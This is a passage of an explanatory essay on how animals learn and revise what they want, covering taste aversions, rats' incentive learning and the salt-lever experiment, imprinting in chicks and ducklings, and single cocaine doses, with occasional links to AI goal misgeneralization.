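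The linear rule doesn't predict this. If a flavour starts with no value, a harmless drink of it produces no error and leaves its weight at 0. After four harmless drinks, the mouse would still learn to avoid it as readily as a flavour it had never met. So the harmless drinks must lower the flavour's learning rate, which the rule treats as fixed. Zimmerman and colleagues found a possible reason. A familiar flavour activated only 17% of the amygdala neurons, half as many as a new one, and it barely triggered a chemical signal that may keep the neurons responsive to later sickness.

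Each harmless drink can also be seen as a distinguishing case. If grape Kool-Aid made mice sick, it would have done so before, so something else is more likely to be the cause. This reasoning is sound for a food that is always poisonous, but it can fail when a familiar food has spoiled. Someone who has long loved chicken but eats a spoiled piece with an unfamiliar sauce will probably end up hating the sauce.

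Rats take time to learn that a new taste is safe. Adaikkan and Rosenblum found that rats drank more of a new-tasting liquid five to eight hours after first trying it than they did the first time, presumably because nothing bad had happened. This learning may be one reason why late nausea has less effect. The rats needed about three safe drinks to lose all their caution.

Some features of a food also produce stronger aversions than others. Bernstein describes an experiment in which rats that smelled almond before a lithium injection showed no aversion to the smell after one trial, while rats that drank saccharin developed a very strong aversion to it. But smell does seem to matter when combined with taste. In surveys, students reported aversions to protein foods, such as meat and eggs, more often than chance would predict, and rats that ate protein and carbohydrate from separate dishes during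 a series of lithium injections developed an aversion only to the protein. Bernstein suspects that protein foods are more prone to aversions because of their strong odour together with their taste.

### From sweet to salty

An aversion to one food often spreads to others that taste similar, and it can also spread to foods that taste different. Ramos, Wu and Turrigiano (2022), in *Strong Aversive Conditioning Triggers a Long-Lasting Generalized Aversion*, used lithium to make rats ill after they drank saccharin, then offered them salt water, which they had never had before the illness. After a moderate dose, the rats avoided the salt water at first but accepted it within 24 hours. After a dose twice as concentrated, they still avoided it 3, 7, 10 and 14 days later.

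The moderate group's aversion narrowed without the rats having to taste salt and find it harmless. *Cell-Type-Specific Synaptic Scaling Mechanisms Differentially Contribute to Associative Learning* attributes this kind of change, from a general memory to a precise one, to a process that adjusts the strength of connections between neurons over hours or days. The rats that had been very ill stopped avoiding salt only after experience with it. A single session was enough, and they continued to avoid saccharin.

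Severe illness may simply have made the rats wary of anything new, though it would be odd for this wariness to last two weeks. Domjan found it in rats that had just been ill, but it faded as they recovered. The electrical recordings from the taste cortex are consistent with two separate memories. Connections between neurons were stronger throughout the cortex after the severe illness, and tasting salt weakened them mainly in the upper layers.

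### Ice cream before chemotherapy

In surveys that Bernstein cites, 38% of people aged from 6 to over 60 reported ever having a food aversion of this kind, as did 57% and 65% of students in two other samples. The students' figures may be higher because of their first experiences of getting drunk. But surveys rely on memory, and people who dislike a food may reconstruct a reason for it.

Bernstein's 1978 study was the first to test taste aversion in humans by experiment. *Ilene Bernstein and conditioned taste aversions in humans* (Roitman, 2022) describes the patients as children receiving outpatient chemotherapy that caused nausea or vomiting. Before treatment, Bernstein randomly assigned some of them to eat Mapletoff, an unusual ice cream flavoured with maple and black walnut, and others to play with a toy. Weeks later, the children who had eaten Mapletoff tended to turn it down and play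 with a toy instead, while those who had never had it ate it happily. Another group, who had eaten Mapletoff before a type of chemotherapy that did not upset the stomach, were glad to have it again. So neither the ice cream nor the nauseating chemotherapy was enough on its own to produce the aversion.

Months later, Bernstein let the children choose between Mapletoff and another odd flavour, Hawaiian Delight. The children who had been sick after Mapletoff ate as much ice cream in total as the others, but less of it was Mapletoff. One pairing had put them off that flavour but not ice cream in general, a much narrower effect than the one in the severely ill rats.

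Curtis, Tan and colleagues (2024) gave the study their lowest quality rating in *The influence of pediatric cancer treatment on taste perception and food hedonics* because of its patient selection, lack of blinding and statistical analysis. Its result is still credible because Bernstein and a colleague later found similar aversions in adults, and the animal experiments closely predict it.

Doctors can use the bias towards new flavours to help protect a patient's normal diet. If a child eats something unfamiliar shortly before treatment, the child develops an aversion to that food more than to their usual foods. *Incidence and impact of food aversions among patients with cancer* notes that several research groups have reported this effect with foods given within an hour before chemotherapy.

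### When the patient knows better

According to Bernstein, people develop strong aversions to foods they ate before chemotherapy or stomach flu even when they clearly know that the food didn't make them sick. Bernstein doesn't compare them with patients who blamed the food, so we can't tell whether knowing the real cause weakens the aversion a little.

Other evidence also indicates that the aversion doesn't depend on a belief about what caused the illness. Rats develop taste aversions even if they are under full anaesthesia while the drug takes effect, and so cannot be working out what made them ill. Pelchat and Rozin surveyed people with food allergies, all of whom avoided the food that caused their reaction. Those whose reaction included nausea said they disliked its taste, whereas those who got hives or mouth sores liked it as much as ever and wished they could eat it. Both groups had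 learned that the food was harmful to them, but only the people with nausea had also gained an aversion to it. Chemotherapy patients can develop an aversion to a food without learning that it is harmful.

Beliefs may still create an aversion. Scientific American's *Remember Wrong to Eat Right* reports an experiment in which psychologists falsely told volunteers that strawberry ice cream had once made them sick. The false memory seemed to put some of them off it. If so, the world model and the value function are not fully separate, as the commenter on Byrnes's work argued about culture. But beliefs might not do much to remove the chemotherapy patient's aversion. Imagining an illness can directly evoke some of the disgust, while the thought "it was the drug" brings no pleasant feeling to attach to the ice cream.

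### A good guess about the wrong cause

A wild rat that falls ill has good reason to blame a new flavour, because poisons usually enter through the mouth and can take hours to act, and taste helps the rat recognize the same food next time. During the Second World War, British researchers trying to exterminate rats and mice found that the animals often took only a small sample of poisoned bait, became very ill, recovered, and afterwards left the bait alone. A rat with no bias would also have had to consider the place, the light and the sounds, and could have found out which was the cause only by risking more poison. Any such test could be fatal, so it makes sense that rats evolved a bias towards blaming taste.

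The same bias becomes a handicap when the cause isn't a food. Chemotherapy reaches the patient through a needle, but no matter how often nausea follows the needle, the taste system can only link the nausea to a flavour, so it misses the true cause. The learner's mistake isn't random, so an observer who knows the bias can predict it, which is why the scapegoat food works.

The harm done by a mistaken aversion depends on what other food is available. A child who stops liking Mapletoff loses very little. In other experiments, Bernstein gave rats with growing tumours a new diet for ten days. They ate less and less of it, and a preference test showed that they had come to dislike it. When Bernstein offered them a different food, their intake nearly doubled. The rats had associated the illness caused by the tumour with their only food, and this made their weight loss worse. Rats that ate familiar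 chow lost less weight, and changing the food every three days also helped. Bernstein's review leaves open whether the same process contributes to weight loss in human patients, who can usually choose something else to eat.

Taste aversions fade if the animal keeps trying the flavour without getting sick. Adaikkan and Rosenblum gave rats lithium to make them sick after they first tasted saccharin, then offered them saccharin and water every day and measured how much of each they drank. Rats given the lithium four to eight hours after the first taste were back to the level of rats with no aversion by the fourth test. Those given it within three hours took until the seventh. Undoing an aversion learned from one experience took several tests, even with the harmless flavour offered every day. Someone who has gone off mushrooms can avoid them indefinitely, so the aversion may never begin to fade.

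## Salt-deprived and thirsty rats: when wanting changes without experience, and when it needs experience

Rats can lose an aversion to something without tasting it again if their bodies begin to need it. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes rats that had learned to avoid a signal for revoltingly salty water. The first time they met the signal while short of sodium, they ran over and chewed it. But in most experiments with thirst and hunger, rats kept working for a drink they no longer needed, or made no extra effort for one they did need, until they had tried it in their new state.

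### The lever that meant salt

Robinson and Berridge implanted tubes in 12 rats to squirt a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into their mouths, because rats won't usually drink water that salty. Before each squirt, a metal lever came out of the wall and a sound played. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

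One night, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the brain's signals of severe sodium deficiency, a state these well-fed animals had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without delivering any liquid. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went to it and within seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their response to the sugar lever didn't change and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not just made levers in general more attractive. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that practice with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to treat another lever as attractive.

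The linear rule from the cake example cannot produce this result, because the rats had received no salt since the injections. Under that rule, the rats would have had to taste the salt, find it good, and raise the lever's value over several trials.

Later that day the rats tasted the salt again, and this time they showed the tongue movements that rats make for pleasant tastes. Several days later, when the rats' sodium was back to normal, Robinson and Berridge presented the lever alone once more, and it partly went back to repelling them. The rats' latest experiences of the strong solution had been pleasant, so a value learned from recent tastes should have stayed high.

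### Working for the wrong drink

*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes an earlier experiment by Dickinson and Dawson that had a different result. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar water and the other for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty and tested them without rewards. The rats favoured the action that had earned sugar water only if they had previously consumed both the sugar water and the pellets while thirsty. Psychologists use the term *incentive learning* for finding out what something is worth in a given bodily state.

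Lopez and colleagues tested whether rats also need it when their thirst goes away. All their rats learned to press a lever for a flavoured, energy-rich drink while thirsty. Beforehand, half had drunk it in three half-hour sessions while thirsty, and half while they had all the water they wanted. The researchers then let some of the rats drink their fill of water, kept the others thirsty, and measured lever pressing as a percentage of each group's last training session:

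| Drink first tried when | State at the test | Pressing with no drink on offer | Pressing once the drink returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Sated | 107% | 77% |
| Sated | Sated | 40% | 71% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% | 85% |
| Sated | Thirsty | 66% | 96% |

The rats in the first row had only ever had the drink while thirsty, and they worked for it as if they still were. They pressed even more than the thirsty rats, but with eight rats in each group that difference could be chance. Their behavior is goal misgeneralization in Byrnes's sense, since their learned values led them to seek a drink that their innate circuits would now have scored lower. Getting the drink again seems to have corrected the mistake. Once pressing produced it, their rate fell below that of the thirsty rats within a half-hour session.

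Rats also make the opposite mistake. In *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999) trained rats that weren't thirsty to press for a drink, then withheld their water. The thirsty rats pressed no more than sated ones unless they had already had the drink while thirsty. The same seems to hold for warmth. Lopez and colleagues mention a study in which rats learned to avoid a heat lamp in a hot room and kept avoiding it in a cold one until they had felt its heat there.

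It isn't clear how little experience would be enough. Lopez and colleagues gave every rat three half-hour sessions, and Lopez and Paredes-Olay gave at least as many, but neither team tested rats after only one. Learning that one sweet drink was worth little without thirst also didn't teach rats the same about a second one. In another experiment by Lopez and colleagues, 24 rats worked for two drinks, having earlier tried one while thirsty and the other while sated. When the researchers tested the rats sated, the rats worked less for the drink they had tried while sated.

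Experience with one drink can carry over to another if the two are similar enough. Shipley and Colwill found that thirsty rats favoured sugar water at once, with no special experience, when it was more dilute. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result and suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which rats have drunk when thirsty all their lives.

These findings complicate the standard test for habits. An animal that keeps working for an unappealing reward may be acting out of habit, or it may be pursuing a goal without yet knowing that the goal has lost its appeal. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues confirmed in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* that rats trained while hungry don't slow down when they are less hungry unless they have previously eaten the pellets while less hungry.

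### The flap and the watermelon

To get food in these experiments, a rat had to press the lever, then walk to a recess in the wall and push open a flap. Balleine noticed that a change in hunger affected flap-opening at once but not lever-pressing, as Byrnes recounts in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). Rats that had learned while hungry and were now full kept pressing the lever but didn't open the flap. Rats that had learned while full and were now hungry pressed the lever slowly but opened the flap often.

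The smell of food behind the flap might have caused the difference. But according to Byrnes, a more systematic 1995 study confirmed that incentive learning matters only slightly when an action brings food almost immediately, and more when the result is delayed.

Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily, eating watermelon one afternoon, then drinking too much wine and vomiting that evening. The next morning, Dickinson was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. The nausea began only within sight of the stalls, and the first mouthful made Dickinson gag. Byrnes thinks the illness had already created an aversion, but only the sight or taste of watermelon could trigger it. Dickinson had to taste watermelon again before the idea of it became unappealing from a distance.

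Balleine and Dickinson found the same in rats that had become averse to a reward they used to work for. The rats pressed the lever less only if they had tasted the reward again after the aversion formed. An animal can therefore become averse to a food after one illness and still plan to get it until it tastes the food again.

### Rescaling a learned value

Four years before the salt experiment was published, Zhang, Berridge and three colleagues proposed a formula for sudden reversals like the one it found, in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). They use *incentive salience* to mean the quality that makes a cue attractive in itself, so that an animal approaches it. They also call this "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from pleasure and from wanting something because one expects it to be good.

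In their model, a change in the body does not alter what the brain has learned about a cue. Each time the animal meets the cue, the brain combines its learned value V with a factor κ (kappa) that represents the body's current state. κ is 1 if the state is the same as during learning, higher if the body now needs the reward more, and between 0 and 1 if it needs it less. For a cue that comes just before its reward, there are two versions:

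incentive salience = κ × V

incentive salience = V + log κ

The first version can strengthen or weaken a cue's value but can't change it from negative to positive. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the value of a cue for disgusting salt settles towards −1.3. With κ at 5, the first version gives −6.5, so a salt-starved rat would hate the lever five times as much as before. The second adds about 1.6, giving about 0.3, and the rat approaches. Multiplying by a negative number would also change the sign, but unlike adding the same amount to each value, it would reverse the order of preference among similar things, making the most disgusting of three salt solutions the most attractive.

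The formula also limits how far ahead a bodily need can act. In the full first version, κ multiplies only the reward that is due next, and anything later keeps its learned value, discounted by a factor γ:

incentive salience = κ × (reward due now) + γ × (learned value of the next situation)

Suppose two cues come in sequence before sugar worth 10, with γ at 0.9. The second cue is worth 10 and the first 9. If κ rises to 2, the second cue's value doubles to 20 and the first's stays at 9. Zhang and colleagues looked for this pattern in the ventral pallidum, a brain region that helps turn reward signals into action. Neurons there normally responded most to the first cue. When rats received amphetamine, which raises κ in the model, the response shifted towards the second cue from its first presentations. The model covers cues rather than actions, but if hunger similarly changed the value of only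 the last action before food, that would explain why it immediately affected the flap and not the lever.

The idea that a cue and a bodily state together produce motivation is older than the formula. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, credits it to the psychologists Bindra and Toates and gives a human example. Volunteers saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Only those who were already thirsty were affected: they poured and drank more of a fruit drink after happy faces and less after angry ones.

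The formula matches the salt result only if κ is large for salt cues and stays at 1 for sugar cues, and it doesn't explain this difference. Zhang and colleagues list how each need affects only its own cues as an unsolved problem. Robinson and Berridge offer a partial answer. They suggest that the rats remembered the sensation of saltiness separately from how unpleasant it had been, so when the lever brought back that sensation, their brains could value it afresh.

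The proposed brain mechanism is also uncertain. Both papers attribute the effect to circuits that rely heavily on the chemical messenger dopamine. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a central part of those circuits, had no effect on animals' appetite for salt, although silencing the whole region did reduce their motivation for it. The formula could still be right if a signal other than dopamine carries κ.

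Other models tie the value of salt directly to the body's needs. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) treats salt as good or bad depending on the animal's sodium level, without relearning. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) adds a function to a standard reinforcement learner that tracks how far the body is from balance. This is a natural way to model salt appetite, but if the brain valued every expected outcome this way, thirsty rats would not need to learn that sugar water is worth working for.

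### Why looking ahead is not enough

Researchers often explain such differences by contrasting model-based learners, which plan ahead, with *model-free* ones, which store a value for each cue or action and change it only through experience.

A model-free rat would have kept avoiding the salt lever, and planning alone wouldn't have helped. A rat that correctly predicts that salt follows the lever still has to decide how good salt is, and every taste it remembers was disgusting. Zhang and colleagues discuss a proposal by Daw, Niv and Dayan for a planner that can recalculate the value of a goal before tasting it in the new state. Such a planner would approach the salt lever. But it would also press for sugar water as soon as it became thirsty, which the rats in the incentive learning experiments did not do.

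Byrnes raises a different objection in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020). To evaluate an imagined event in a new bodily state, the brain would need to run its innate reward circuits on something that isn't happening. Byrnes doubts it can, because those circuits depend on hormones, several brain regions and thousands of pain receptors.

### Byrnes's two routes

Byrnes's 2024 account explains both results with the same parts as the cake example: the value function, the hundreds of narrower predictors, and the innate circuits, whose only information about the future comes from these learned predictions. On this account, a change in the body can affect what an animal wants in either of two ways.

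Thirst can change what a rat wants through the value function, which is one way wanting can change. If a rat drinks sugar water while thirsty, its value function learns that feeling thirsty while thinking of sugar water leads to something good. When the rat is thirsty again and looks at the lever, it thinks of the drink, and the plan to get it is appealing. Without that experience, the value function hasn't learned that thirst is relevant.

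In the other route, the salt lever triggers the same prediction, roughly "salt is coming", whatever state the rat is in. An innate circuit then assigns that prediction a value based on how much sodium the body has. In a salt-starved rat that value is very high, so the rat doesn't have to learn anything new.

The innate circuits must also contain a rule that drinking is good when thirsty, so Byrnes has to explain why it didn't help the thirsty rats. He proposes that the specific predictions fade within seconds or after a few intermediate steps, whereas general value extends much further back. The salt arrived eight seconds after the lever appeared, just as the lever withdrew. The sugar water came only after the rat had pressed the lever, walked to the recess and opened the flap. In this account, the thirsty rat's brain did predict a drink at the lever, but the prediction was too weak there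 to reach the circuit containing the rule.

Dickinson and Balleine had made a similar distinction in *Motivational control of goal directed action* (1994). They argued that a cue linked to an outcome can motivate an animal according to its current needs without any experience of the outcome in that state, but that the animal has to learn how much to value the goal of its own action. Byrnes accepts most of the evidence for this but thinks the delay matters more than whether the animal is responding to a cue or acting for a goal.

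A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas seems at first to contradict Byrnes, because salt-starved rats immediately pressed a lever more even though the salt water had been a short walk away. In Byrnes's simplified description, the cage had one door to salt water and another to plain water. For some rats, the lever opened the salt-water door and the plain-water door opened by itself. For the rest, the lever opened the plain-water door and the salt-water door opened by itself. When the researchers made the rats crave salt and sealed both doors, the two groups pressed equally often. Rats that had encountered more salt water in training pressed more, whether or not the lever had ever given them access to it. Byrnes suggests that simply being in the cage made the rats expect salt, and that the lever was an obvious outlet for their excitement.

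Byrnes is still unsure about the salt lever. The rats may have been slightly short of sodium at times and eaten slightly salty food. If so, their value functions could have learned the rule in a mild form and generalized it. In the January 2026 update to the 2024 post, Byrnes also concedes that the claim about fading predictions was too simple, at least for people, since after that mouthful the idea of watermelon alone would probably have nauseated Dickinson. A pause of several seconds between the salt lever and the salt would be a fairly direct test. If the specific predictions fade as quickly as Byrnes thinks, the pause should make the lever much less attractive to salt-starved rats.

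### An explanation that Byrnes withdrew

Byrnes's 2020 post explained the salt result as planning. In his account, seeing the lever reminded the rat of salt, and an innate circuit rewarded that thought because the rat needed salt. The rat then imagined going over to nibble the lever, liked the idea and did it. Byrnes has since marked the post as deprecated, saying it has "kernels of truth but also lots of mistakes and confusions".

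One mistake concerned the lever, since nibbling it had never produced salt and so made no sense as a plan for getting any. In a later comment, Byrnes proposed that when the brainstem predicts something very good, it in effect signals the cortex to go ahead with whatever thought is active. That thought is usually of the action that brings the good thing. In the experiment, the salt had always come regardless of what the rat did, and the rat happened to be paying attention to the lever.

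Taken at face value, the post also wrongly implied that rats would get the incentive learning tasks right the first time. Byrnes hadn't known about those experiments when writing it. Byrnes later revised which brain regions were involved, but kept the idea that a learned predictor signals to innate circuits when the animal is expecting salt. Dickinson read an early draft of the replacement, which had a different thesis, and Byrnes writes that the criticism was devastating.

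### Wanting something for the first time

An observer could not have predicted the rats' sudden interest in the salt lever from their behaviour alone. The rats had always avoided the lever over dozens of trials, and more trials in the same state would only have made the aversion look more settled. To predict the change, the observer would have needed to know that the rats associated the lever with saltiness and had an innate rule about sodium. Anyone testing a learner faces the same problem if the learner has a want that nothing has yet triggered.

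Such a rule is useful because an animal that had to discover the value of salt by trial and error might die first. Robinson and Berridge cite a report that elephants in Kenya that once chewed salty rocks in a volcanic cave follow the smell of the volcano's smoke back to the mountain. But the rule specifies only what the animal needs. Experience determines where it looks, so a learned association can lead elephants to salt but also led the rats to chew a piece of metal.

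The incentive learning rats lacked a connection between an innate rule and a learned plan. Tasting a drink a few times in the right state supplied the connection, but only for that drink. Before then, the rats could carry out the plan but be wrong about whether it was worth doing.

Byrnes's 2020 post considers copying the salt mechanism in an AI. One module would learn to recognize what the AI was thinking about from its internal activity, and a fixed rule would reward the AI for thinking about the right things. Byrnes called the idea interesting but did not recommend it. The mechanism could give an AI a suitable goal for a situation it had never met, as the rats had for sodium deficiency. But the AI might pursue whatever it happened to be attending to when the rule first applied.

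## Ducklings and first doses of drugs: attachments and cravings formed on first contact

Newly hatched ducklings, goslings and chicks become attached to one of the first things they see, usually their mother, and follow it around. Biologists call this *filial imprinting*. According to *Back to basics*, an article on the history of attachment theory, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen observed that young greylag goslings and jackdaws didn't recognize their own species but strongly followed the first moving object nearby. Lumen Learning's *Getting All your Ducklings in a Row* adds that Lorenz's goslings followed him, as well as balls and blocks.

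If evolution counts as the designer, a gosling that follows a biologist is a clear case of goal misgeneralization. The gosling walks and keeps up well, but it has learned the proxy goal of staying near the first thing it saw move instead of the intended goal of staying near its mother. In a nest, both goals usually lead it to follow the same animal.

The rule from the cake example needs a reward, so it doesn't easily explain imprinting. *Ducklings imprint on chromatic heterogeneity* points out that birds imprint through exposure alone, and that neither ducks nor hens feed their young. Imprinting is more like the salt lever example, in which experience supplies the object for an innate rule.

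### Fifteen minutes with a red box

*Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) describes the usual laboratory procedure for imprinting. A chick with almost no visual experience spends time near a red box or a blue cylinder, which rotates and glows from inside. Later the chick can approach either object. Its preference score is the percentage of its approach that goes towards the familiar object, so 50 means no preference and 100 means it approached only that object.

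Fifteen minutes of exposure can produce a preference that lasts at least two days. The exposure has to happen during a sensitive period in the first days after hatching. Thyroid hormones help control this period, but extra hormone can't extend it beyond about ten days.

An hour of exposure gave about the same score as fifteen minutes. The extra time made a difference only when researchers gave some of the chicks a session with the other object the next day. That session weakened their preference for the original object, but less so after the longer training. Two chicks can therefore look equally attached in a simple test but differ in how easily a new object draws them away.

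Whether chicks follow an object they have seen also depends on when they sleep afterwards. In another experiment, chicks saw the red box for two hours in total. One group could then rest in the dark from 5 to 11 hours after training began. A turning wheel kept waking the other group during those hours, and those chicks rested in the following six. The chicks that rested first had an average score of 84.8, while those that rested later averaged 56.2, which is close to no preference.

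Learning to recognize an individual takes longer. Chicks needed four 50-minute sessions with a stuffed jungle fowl before they preferred it to another stuffed jungle fowl. Shortly after first contact, chicks also go through a stage when they prefer something slightly different from the familiar object. McCabe explains that this preference could help a chick learn what its mother looks like from other angles and in other light. When researchers showed chicks two views of a model hen in quick alternation, the chicks later found the views harder to tell apart, apparently because they had grouped them as one bird. A chick in a nest thus gathers varied examples of what to follow, which makes it less likely to become attached to only one view of a hen.

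### The pull of a head and neck

Chicks also have preferences that they don't learn from exposure. A chick that has never seen a hen tends to approach a model jungle fowl, mainly because of its head and neck. This preference appears only after mild stimulation, such as being picked up, and not if the chick sits quietly in a dark incubator. The chicks will approach a stuffed duck too, or even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator, so the preference isn't specific to hens. Chicks are also drawn to things that move like animals.

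McCabe describes a theory in which this pull brings the chick close to a suitable animal and imprinting then teaches it that animal's features. The pull and imprinting depend on different mechanisms, since a toxin that impairs imprinting leaves the pull intact. The pull is an inductive bias, like the rats' readiness to blame a taste for their nausea, but it affects what the chicks are exposed to rather than which part of an event they blame.

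If nothing hen-like is available, a chick can still imprint on a box or cylinder, but the resulting preference is weaker than for an object that chicks approach spontaneously, according to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*. A built-in preference can also override what a bird has learned. In *Imprinting on time-structured acoustic stimuli in ducklings*, ducklings became familiar with sounds separated by silences of a certain length. When given a choice, they went to duck calls even if the silences between the calls were an unfamiliar length.

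### Ducklings that followed a relation

In 2016, Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik of the University of Oxford tested whether ducklings can imprint on a relation between objects. According to *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, the ducklings spent about 30 minutes with a moving pair of objects whose shapes or colours either matched or differed. Each duckling then chose between two new pairs, one matching and one not.

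Life Lines' *Study suggests ducklings understand same vs different* (2016) reports that 32 of 47 ducklings followed the new pair that had the familiar relation when tested with shapes, and 45 of 66 did when tested with colours. Both are 68%, a little below the "about three-quarters" in University of Oxford's *Bird-brained?*. If ducklings chose at random, splits at least this uneven would occur about one time in 50 for shape and one in 200 for colour. Wright and Kelly (2017) point out in *Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning* that other animals learn the same concepts much more gradually in tasks that reward correct answers.

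Those odds depend on how the researchers decided which pair each duckling preferred, and critics objected to their method. Hupé (2017), in *Comment on "Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of 'same or different'"*, argued that a more robust analysis cast doubt on the conclusions. Jan Langbein and Birger Puppe also reanalysed the data and found that the effect held for shape but not for colour, according to Cosmos' *Double doubts on duckling data*. Martinho and Kacelnik defended their analysis, and Martinho told Gizmodo that they would repeat the experiment with changes prompted by the comments.

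Later experiments have given mixed support to the broader idea. *Ducklings imprint on chromatic heterogeneity* reports that ducklings can learn to prefer a mixture of colours as such. The experiment with sounds and silences found only a weak bias towards the familiar timing when the choices differed only in timing, a result reported as suggestive. Neither experiment directly repeated the 2016 test.

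Even if the original result is right, it doesn't show that the relation was the main thing the ducklings learned. Neither new pair contained the shapes or colours they had seen, so only the relation could make one pair more familiar than the other. A duckling that had followed two red balls might still have preferred a single red ball to a pair of matching green ones, but the test didn't offer that choice. 36 of the 113 ducklings went to the pair with the unfamiliar relation. Some of them may have been in the stage when young birds prefer slight novelty, though nobody has tested this explanation.

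### Whether a bird can lose its first attachment

*Parental behavior and newborn attachment in birds* calls imprinting irreversible, but McCabe's evidence suggests this is not always true. Chicks' preference for the original object weakened after a single session with a new one. It also weakened when chicks that had imprinted on a box or cylinder then lived with other chicks. However, the chicks may still have preferred the original object, and they had spent at most a few hours with an object that had no head or neck.

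A whole upbringing with the wrong species can have lasting effects. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* describes a mallard drake raised by greylag geese alongside mallard siblings. As an adult, such a drake flocks with mallards but courts greylags. It learned whom to flock with from its siblings and whom to court from its foster mother, so its upbringing gave it a suitable goal for flocking but an unsuitable one for courtship.

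An attachment can also limit the experience that might correct it. A chick that stays beside a box sees less of other birds, unless its attraction to the shape of a head and neck draws it away or someone puts it in with other birds. A chick that imprints on its mother could also make the mistake of later courting a bird very like her, but a preference for slight novelty reduces that risk. McCabe reports that Japanese quail preferred their first cousins to the birds they had grown up with.

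### One dose in one room

Chicks imprint only when they are very young, but a first dose of a drug can change what even an adult animal seeks. In Byrnes's theory, a craving for cocaine begins with taking the drug rather than reading about it. Experiments on rodents show that a single dose can have a large effect.

The simplest of these experiments measures whether an animal later spends more time where it felt the drug. In *Combining ethanol and cocaine exposure during adolescence increased cocaine reward sensitivity* (2025), Colom-Rocha and García-Fuster injected 14 rats with cocaine and 12 with salt water, then shut each rat for 20 minutes in one of two compartments with different walls and floors. The next day the rats could move freely between the compartments. The rats given cocaine spent 7.7 percentage points more of their time in the compartment where they had been shut than the rats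 given salt water did. The standard error was 4.1 points, so the true effect could be quite small.

*A Novel Peripheral Action of PICK1 Inhibition in Inflammatory Pain* reports that mice strongly prefer a striped compartment to a grey one, but that one dose of cocaine or amphetamine in the grey compartment was enough to shift their preference towards it.

The drug came from a syringe, but the animals partly credited the room for its effects. Their behaviour doesn't show whether they would plan to get more of the drug, because they may just have liked the room better.

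A 2004 experiment by Roberto Ciccocioppo, Friedbert Weiss and a colleague, described by the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, came closer to measuring drug seeking. For two hours, rats could press a lever for infusions of cocaine while white noise played, and they pressed it 43 times on average. The researchers then turned off the noise, disconnected the lever and kept returning the rats to the chamber until they pressed it no more than five times an hour in three sessions in a row. When the noise came back on, the rats started pressing again, even though they got no cocaine. The researchers repeated the test every three months, and the noise still made the rats press the lever after a year.

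By contrast, rats that had worked for sweetened condensed milk pressed 80 times in their single session, but once they had given up, the noise didn't get them pressing again, either immediately or three months later. The kind of reward mattered more than the number of presses. This is a reason to doubt that every strong pleasure creates equally persistent desires. It doesn't refute Byrnes's story of wanting cake for years after one slice, because the test measured whether a noise could revive an abandoned action, and the rats may still have wanted milk.

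The cocaine session probably included dozens of doses, so it was a single experience only in the sense that it happened on one afternoon. During retraining, the rats learned that the lever no longer worked when the chamber was quiet, but not that it no longer worked when there was noise.

### A change in the brain that is not a desire

One dose of cocaine also physically changes the brain. It strengthens the connections through which the chemical messenger glutamate excites dopamine-releasing cells in the ventral tegmental area, so these cells will probably release more dopamine the next time glutamate reaches them. Glutamate acts on the cells through two kinds of receptor, AMPA and NMDA, and a rise in the current through AMPA receptors relative to NMDA receptors shows that a connection has become stronger. Neuroscientists call this strengthening *long-term potentiation*, and it also occurs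 in ordinary learning.

In 2001, Ungless, Whistler, Malenka and Bonci injected mice with cocaine, at 15 milligrams per kilogram, or salt water. Zickler (2001), in *Altered Cellular Activity May Be First Step in Progression to Cocaine Addiction*, reports that the ratio of AMPA to NMDA current was higher in the cocaine group after one day and after five days, but not after ten. Malenka told Zickler that this finding alone did not explain compulsive drug seeking.

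In a 2003 experiment described by NIDA, Malenka's group found the same change after single doses of amphetamine, morphine, nicotine and alcohol, but not after an antidepressant or an antiseizure drug. They also found it in mice a day after making them swim for several minutes in a tank with no way out. Since the mice presumably did not want to swim there again, the change cannot by itself be a desire for whatever caused it, although it may make an animal more responsive to a drug it receives later.

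The strengthened connections onto dopamine neurons may still help to create a desire. *Cocaine-induced potentiation of synaptic strength in dopamine neurons* (Dong, Saal and colleagues, 2004) studied mice that lacked part of the AMPA receptor and whose connections did not strengthen after cocaine. Repeated doses still made these mice increasingly active, but they did not come to prefer the place where they had received the drug. Dong and colleagues suggest that the stronger connections help attach value to the drug's surroundings. However, the mice lacked the receptor part throughout their brains, so the missing preference could have another cause. *Glutamate Receptors on Dopamine Neurons Control the Persistence of Cocaine Seeking* (2008) concludes that the strengthening does not produce the drug's short-term effects on behaviour but may start a process that makes drug seeking persist.

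The change seems to last longer when the animal takes the drug for itself. According to *eIF2α-mediated translational control regulates the persistence of cocaine-induced LTP*, it fades within ten days whether rodents have been exposed to cocaine once or repeatedly. But *Cocaine but not natural reward self-administration nor passive cocaine infusion* (2008) reports that it was still present after three months in rats that had worked for cocaine, and not in rats that had received it passively. Working for food or sugar produced only a brief change. If these results are right, the animal's own actions, as well as the dose, affect how long the change lasts.

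### How many people become dependent

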